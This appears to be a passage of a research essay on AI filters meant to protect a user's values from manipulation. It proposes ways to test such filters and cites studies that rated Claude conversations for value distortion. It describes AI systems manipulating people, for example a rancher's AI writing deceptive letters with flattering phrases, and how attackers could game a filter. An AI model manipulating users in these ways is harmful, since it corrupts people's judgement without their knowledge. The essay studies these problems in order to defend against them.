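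A fuller set of rules might cover values, but it would then reflect the views of whoever had the power to pass it. Several American states have made it a crime to record secretly inside farms and similar businesses, and courts have struck down some of these laws. If a filter had to screen out illegally made recordings, whether it blocked the film from Mara's plant could depend on which state the plant was in. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* recommends auditing and more democratic control of AI because manipulation is so hard to define. Democratic control makes the choice of definition more accountable, but a majority can also be wrong about animals.

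### A market in filters

If people could choose among many filters, no company or majority would have to decide for everyone. A devout family could buy one filter and an atheist another. An argument that one filter blocked would still reach people who used other filters, so a single trainer's mistake would do less damage to society. Having a choice of filters is probably the strongest protection against freezing everyone's values at once.

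It works less well for individual customers, who can't see what a filter has blocked. Suppose two filters stop the same number of frauds, but one lets through ten well-founded criticisms of Mara's business each year and the other lets through none. She will find the second more pleasant and just as safe. Developers who compete for customers like Mara will learn to flatter them. She could ask an independent reviewer to compare the filters, but she would have to choose a reviewer whose idea of a well-founded criticism she trusted.

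Readers of Buck Shlegeris's scenario about sealed religious communities argued in 2025 over whether AI companies' rules would prevent such a scenario. One thought they would, because the leading developers' published rules arguably require their models to be objective. Another read OpenAI's Spec as permitting most of what Shlegeris described. On this reading, a community could use the model to produce gripping entertainment that suited its beliefs, as long as it wasn't plainly propaganda. Its leaders could also write a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to keep members from information that conflicted with the community's ideology. This reader wasn't sure OpenAI should prevent this, since it would be strange for a private company to decide which beliefs people may protect.

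The texts OpenAI has published since then mostly support the second reader. They make truthfulness and objectivity defaults that explicit instructions can override. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity on purpose, but the promise covers its own products, such as ChatGPT, and wouldn't bind a church that built an app on the same model. Anthropic does require Claude to tell users what it can't help with, even when the business deploying it has restricted the subject, so that they can look elsewhere. That would let a curious teenager know that something was missing, but a teenager in a community that screens every other source may have nowhere else to look.

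Another commenter expected, without much confidence, that sealed communities would not stay sealed. The commenter thought nobody would sell a chatbot that stopped its user from ever talking to an honest one, so most people would eventually meet an honest chatbot that cared about their welfare and would keep talking with them until they had worked things through. A reply pointed out that people will reasonably want an AI to supervise their own and their children's conversations with unfamiliar chatbots, because some of those chatbots will try to rob them. To people inside the community, an honest chatbot that undermines the faith also looks like a threat.

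Shlegeris compared the situation to home schooling, which America allows. He thought it would be illiberal to make every AI promote an official policy on how people should reflect and revise their beliefs. But without one, he expected people to buy AIs that agreed with them. Another reader conceded that some people would, but doubted that enough would do so to split society. They disagree partly about what customers will want, and the companies' rules don't settle that, because a customer who dislikes one company's rules can go to another.

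### How far a filter can be neutral

A filter can't be completely neutral, because it needs a definition of manipulation, and even honest people who understand the alternatives choose different definitions for moral reasons. Having no filter isn't neutral either, because the most skilful persuaders then have the most influence on what people come to value.

Neutrality comes in degrees, however, and it's easiest when the dispute is about facts. An assistant can tell Mara that the rancher doesn't exist, and check whether the film comes from her plant, without any opinion about meat. It can also hold the meat industry's lobbyists to the same standards of honesty as the activists. People who disagree about animals could accept both practices.

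Moral arguments leave much less common ground. A filter would need an account of good philosophical reasoning to judge the employee's reasoning by a standard that didn't come from its trainer's morals, and Dai thinks nobody has such an account yet. Dai calls this problem metaphilosophy in *Wei Dai's Shortform* and writes that solving it may take decades.

Even then, people might not accept the solution. In the discussion of Shlegeris's scenario, one commenter hoped for a solution that most people would agree to, so that nobody had to impose it. Another feared that many people would judge any theory of good reasoning by whether it spared their most important beliefs, and that they could be persuaded only by methods that work equally well for falsehoods. The first replied that a good theory might appeal to everyone before anybody had worked out which beliefs it threatened. That could secure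 agreement, but a devout man who accepted the theory before knowing which beliefs it threatened might later feel tricked.

For now, the least partisan option for Mara's assistant is to deliver the employee's letter without a warning and offer to discuss it if she asks. Even this is not neutral, because it relies on the assumption that she is safe with an honest argument, which Mill would have accepted and Shlegeris's pastor would not.

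## Testing a filter for wrongful blocks and missed manipulation

A trainer has to know when a person's values have really changed before counting a filter's mistakes. Moral judgements vary from day to day even when nobody is trying to influence them, and a filter that treats this variation as a change in values will flag manipulation where there is none.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's answers to the same moral question vary. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight characteristics, such as years on the waiting list, dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices, including six cases that came up twice, with the details shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at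 least three sessions, on average about two days apart. They changed their answers 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case, and most often on hard cases, where each patient had several advantages over the other.

Suppose Mara's assistant asks her the same 20 moral questions before and after she reads a letter, and each time she departs from her usual answer with probability *q*. Her two answers to a question then differ with probability 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is 11% if *q* is 6% and 32% if *q* is 20%. On average, about two to six of her answers would change even without the letter. The assistant therefore needs to measure how much her answers vary without a letter, as Teng and colleagues tried to do with their small-talk rounds. This variation is greatest on hard questions, where a good argument is also most likely to change someone's mind.

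Keswani and colleagues then trained several kinds of model to predict the choices. Error rates were 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people whose repeated answers and general pattern of choices were both unstable than for people who were stable in both. For the unstable group, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate over later sessions. If some of that instability comes from moral uncertainty, a filter that predicts people's values from their past choices will be least accurate for those still making up their minds.

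Choices alone don't show why someone changed. Some participants relied on fewer characteristics as the sessions went on. A woman might start by weighing all eight and end by considering little except how many years of life each patient would gain. She would make the same choices whether she was tired and taking a shortcut or had worked out what she thinks matters, but an assistant should respect the change only in the second case. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well, though a manipulated person can also give reasons, some of them supplied by the manipulator. Repeating a question within a session helps a little, since answers that conflict within half an hour look like noise, but it could miss the effect of a bad night's sleep, which could shift all of a day's answers together.

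### Rating conversations for distorted values

A trainer could instead rate the conversations that might change a person. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?* for 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's model Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are inauthentic, or her actions don't fit her values. A transcript rarely reveals someone's authentic values, so they mostly rated the potential for harm. "Value judgment distortion potential" arises when a user hands moral judgements over to the AI.

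Claude itself rated each conversation "none" if the AI helped the user clarify her own values, "mild" if she occasionally asked for its opinion, "moderate" if she regularly relied on it to say what is right, and "severe" if she treated its values as more authoritative than hers. In Anthropic's summary, about one conversation in 2,100 was severe, one in 210 moderate and one in 70 mild.

To check the ratings, Sharma and colleagues had a person rate 50 conversations on this and six other scales. Claude's rating matched the person's 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. Coming within one level is fairly easy on a four-level scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would do so for every rating except "severe".

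The rubric is based on the assumption that each person has her own values and must discover them for herself. An AI that substitutes its judgement for hers may therefore disempower her even if its judgement is good. This means the trainer doesn't have to say which values are correct, but it favours the values a person already holds. If Mara says twenty times that cattle don't matter and Claude simply agrees, that counts as no distortion of her value judgements. But if Claude tells her once, very confidently, that slaughtering cattle is wrong, and she defers to it, that can count as moderate distortion.

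The rubric does not measure whether an argument is sound. Suppose Mara asks Claude about the employee's letter, Claude defends its reasoning with confidence, and she decides to close the plant. The rubric will probably flag the conversation if she agrees at once, but the rating should be lower if she raises objections and Claude answers them, because pushback counts as a sign that she is working out her own view. That is a reasonable sign to look for, but it will be missing when someone raises no objections because she immediately sees that the argument is right.

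Sharma and colleagues use a separate rubric for actual distortion, which exempts what they call "genuine moral learning". It counts a user's values as distorted only if the user adopted a value from the AI and later regretted or disowned it because of the AI's influence. The rubric would not flag a sound argument that Mara still accepts, but it would also miss manipulation that she never discovers. It also treats "I've decided" as a sign of legitimate development, in contrast to "you convinced me", though people say "you convinced me" about good arguments too. Sharma and colleagues found no actual value distortion in the 1.5 million conversations, but they warn against reading this as evidence that none occurred, since people may not return to a conversation to report their regret.

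### Reversing the conclusion and varying the method

Four proposed tests could give a trainer better evidence about a filter. None of the studies described so far ran them on a protective filter, although some tried something similar or produced useful materials.

A reversal test would show whether a filter reacts to an argument's conclusion. The tester writes pairs of letters that use the same kind of reasoning, tone and evidence, with one letter urging Mara to sell her business and the other urging her to keep it. He then counts the pairs in which the filter blocks only one letter. Suppose it does so in 22 of 100 pairs, and in 18 of those it blocks the letter for selling. If the filter favored neither conclusion and its verdicts only varied at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 230 tests. Because verdicts can vary at random, the tester should submit each letter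 several times. Sharma and colleagues noticed that the model they used to grade AI replies sometimes gave different verdicts on replies with no apparent difference.

Fair pairs are difficult to write because the two letters must rest on equally good evidence, and somebody has to judge whether they do. The employee's letter says that cattle feel pain. If the reversed letter says that they don't, it contains a false claim, and the filter may be right to treat it differently. People on both sides of the dispute could write and rate the pairs together, which would at least expose their disagreements.

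The method test keeps the conclusion the same and changes how the sender argues for it. One letter urging Mara to sell might be honest and signed, while others use a false name, an invented statistic or a threat. The filter should deliver the honest letter and block the rest. The grader used by Sharma and colleagues sometimes gave different verdicts on identical advice because one reply had added a phrase such as "but you know best". A tester should therefore add such phrases to the manipulative letters, since the rancher's AI would learn to use them.

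A filter can pass one of these tests and fail the other, as four imaginary filters show:

| What the filter blocks | Honest letter for selling | Honest letter for keeping | Deceptive letter for selling | Deceptive letter for keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All deception | Deliver | Deliver | Block | Block |
| All arguments for selling | Block | Deliver | Block | Deliver |
| All moral persuasion | Block | Block | Block | Block |
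| Deception in letters for selling | Deliver | Deliver | Block | Deliver |

The filter that blocks all moral persuasion passes the reversal test perfectly, but it would keep Mara's values from changing. The filter that checks for deception only in letters that argue for selling passes the method test if the tester uses only those letters. It protects Mara from the rancher but not from the meat industry's lobbyists.

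Passing both tests would be good evidence that a filter responds to the methods the tester chose, on the subjects he chose. It wouldn't show that his list of bad methods is right. If he counts an emotional sermon as manipulation, a filter that blocks every sermon will pass. Passing also wouldn't show that the filter can catch an attacker who picks the best of a dozen honest drafts.

### Arguments against slavery

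A historical test would check whether a filter would have frozen the values of an earlier century. Suppose the principal is a respected English merchant in 1788 who invests in slave voyages and sees nothing wrong with them. The tester gives the filter this man's values to protect, then sends it the case against slavery, including the diagram published that year of people packed into the slave ship *Brookes*. The tester also includes some deceptive material against slavery, such as a forged confession by a ship's captain, to check that the filter isn't simply delivering everything on that side.

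Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProgressGym* to teach AI systems to follow and anticipate moral progress, so that AI wouldn't entrench today's moral blind spots. Its materials might also help test a filter. They include 38 gigabytes of text dated from 1221 to 2022, and two models for each of nine centuries, trained on that text to stand in for the people of the time.

The texts are a good source of period arguments, but the models are less suitable. Qiu and colleagues made them by further training Llama 3, which had already learned from modern text. They acknowledge that the results reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent. A filter built on any modern model has a similar problem. It may let the abolitionists' arguments through because the model has learned that they won, which would be weak evidence of how the filter would treat a cause whose outcome nobody knows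 yet.

A model trained only on old text would avoid this. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes such models for Polish, points out that they have no later knowledge to suppress. For English, *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presents a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on text written before 1931. In *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, Talkie beat modern models in every category at assigning high probability to authentic period answers. Some modern models did worse than chance, apparently because they assigned higher probability to wrong answers in a modern style.

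Talkie also has a modern twin with the same design and the same amount of training computation, according to talkie-lm, the team's model page. A tester could build the same filter on both models. If only the modern twin's filter let a reformer's arguments through, the likely reason would be the twin's knowledge of later history.

Even these models can pick up later attitudes when developers train them to follow instructions. During this training, another language model judged Talkie's answers and could have passed on modern opinions. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) limited the answers in their training examples to vocabulary from historical documents, but old words can still express modern opinions.

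Both models' training text also ends too late for the merchant, since Britain and the United States had abolished slavery decades before 1913. The models would suit causes that were still undecided, such as votes for women in Britain in 1913. A model whose training text ended in 1788 would need far more text than *ProgressGym* offers. *ProgressGym*'s collection of early English books has about 7 billion characters. At roughly four characters per token (the word fragments that models read) and the 20 tokens per parameter that *Wieszcz-XIX* uses as a guide, that is enough for a model of about 90 million parameters, less than a hundredth of Talkie's size.

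With a suitable model, passing this test would show that the filter's design doesn't automatically protect an era's worst convictions from honest criticism. But a tester chooses slavery as the test case because he already believes abolition was progress. The merchant would have called the same result a failure, since the filter let through the arguments he wanted it to block.

Qiu and colleagues describe their approach as strictly value-neutral because it assumes nothing in advance about the direction of progress. Their measure of progress does contain an assumption, however. If *c*ₖ is the similarity between a model's values and those of century *k*, numbered from 1 to 9, the model's score is in essence

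max(*c*₁, …, *c*₉) + max(*c*₂, …, *c*₉) + … + *c*₉.

Similarity to the last century can count in all nine terms, while similarity to the first can count in only one. A model that matched the 21st century perfectly and the others not at all would score 9, and one that matched only the 13th would score 1. The formula therefore favors later values regardless of what they are. The Atlantic slave trade grew enormously between the 16th and 18th centuries. If the texts reflect growing acceptance of it, a model would score higher for accepting it too.

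The tester could rely less on hindsight by including arguments for reforms that many educated people once thought progressive and later generations rejected, such as the compulsory sterilisation of people whom eugenicists called unfit. A filter that checks only methods of persuasion should let through an honest argument for compulsory sterilisation as readily as one against slavery. If the tester wants the filter to block the first and let through the second, he wants it to apply his own view of progress, and he should say so.

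### Releasing blocked messages at random

The other tests use material that a tester has written or selected. To learn about the messages a filter actually blocks, the trainer could release a random sample of them and follow what happens. Sharma and colleagues did something comparable with a small model that screened out conversations before the main rating. They ran both the screen and the full rubric on 5,000 conversations and found that the screen had discarded about 12% of those that the full rubric rated moderate or severe on at least one scale. Their test measured agreement between two automated systems, whereas releasing blocked messages would show how people respond to them.

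Mara's assistant blocks 98 legitimate messages and 18 corrupting ones a year. Releasing one in ten of these would deliver about ten legitimate messages and two corrupting ones a year to someone like her. Twelve messages are too few for a precise estimate, so the trainer would have to combine results from many users. Those users should agree beforehand to take part, knowing that some of the released messages will be attempts to manipulate them. The assistant shouldn't label the released messages, since that would change how people read them. It could still withhold threats and obvious frauds, but the test then wouldn't measure how well the filter handles them.

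Attackers could exploit the releases. If the filter releases each blocked message with probability 0.1, a sender who tries twenty times has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. Sampling by sender instead of by message would reduce this risk, as long as the attacker can't easily pose as new senders.

The trainer also needs a comparison group, because if Mara gives up her business after receiving a released message, she might have done so anyway. The filter chooses at random which blocked messages to release, so he can compare people who received one with similar people whose message stayed blocked. He can count money lost to fraud, or check whether a released film was genuine. If the released messages are mostly true and rarely lose people money, he has good evidence that the filter is too strict about facts and fraud. He still wouldn't know whether the changes in people's values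 were legitimate.

Sampling blocked messages can't reveal missed manipulation either, because the messages containing it were delivered. Checking delivered messages at random is inefficient when manipulation is rare. If two of Mara's 884 delivered messages are corrupting, a random check of 50 has only about an 11% chance of finding at least one of them. Planting known manipulative letters, as in the method test, would be quicker, but it would test the filter only against the kinds of manipulation that testers know how to write.

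### Why later approval is weak evidence

Asking a person months later whether she is glad her values changed is not a reliable test of the change, because successful manipulation produces approval too. In a separate sample of conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Conversations that showed signs of actual value distortion received a smaller share of positive ratings than average, which is unsurprising because regret was part of the definition.

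Approval is useful evidence only if legitimate changes produce it more often than manipulation does. Suppose that half of the changes under review are legitimate, and that 90% of people who changed legitimately approve afterwards, compared with 85% of people whom somebody manipulated. Learning that a person approves then raises the probability that her change was legitimate from 50% to just

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.85) ≈ 51%.

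A trainer who tuned his filter to maximise later approval would be rewarding manipulation almost as much as moral growth.

The trainer would learn more by first telling people everything he knows about who influenced them and how, as Christman's test requires. If only 30% of the manipulated people still approved after hearing this, approval would raise the probability to 75%. This helps only if the trainer has found out what happened. If he hasn't, for example because a skilled attacker left no trace, people will be approving of an incomplete story.

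Regret is often better evidence than approval, because a manipulator usually tries to prevent regret, but it isn't conclusive. Mara might close the plant for reasons she still accepts, miss her father's firm badly, and wish nobody had sent her the film.
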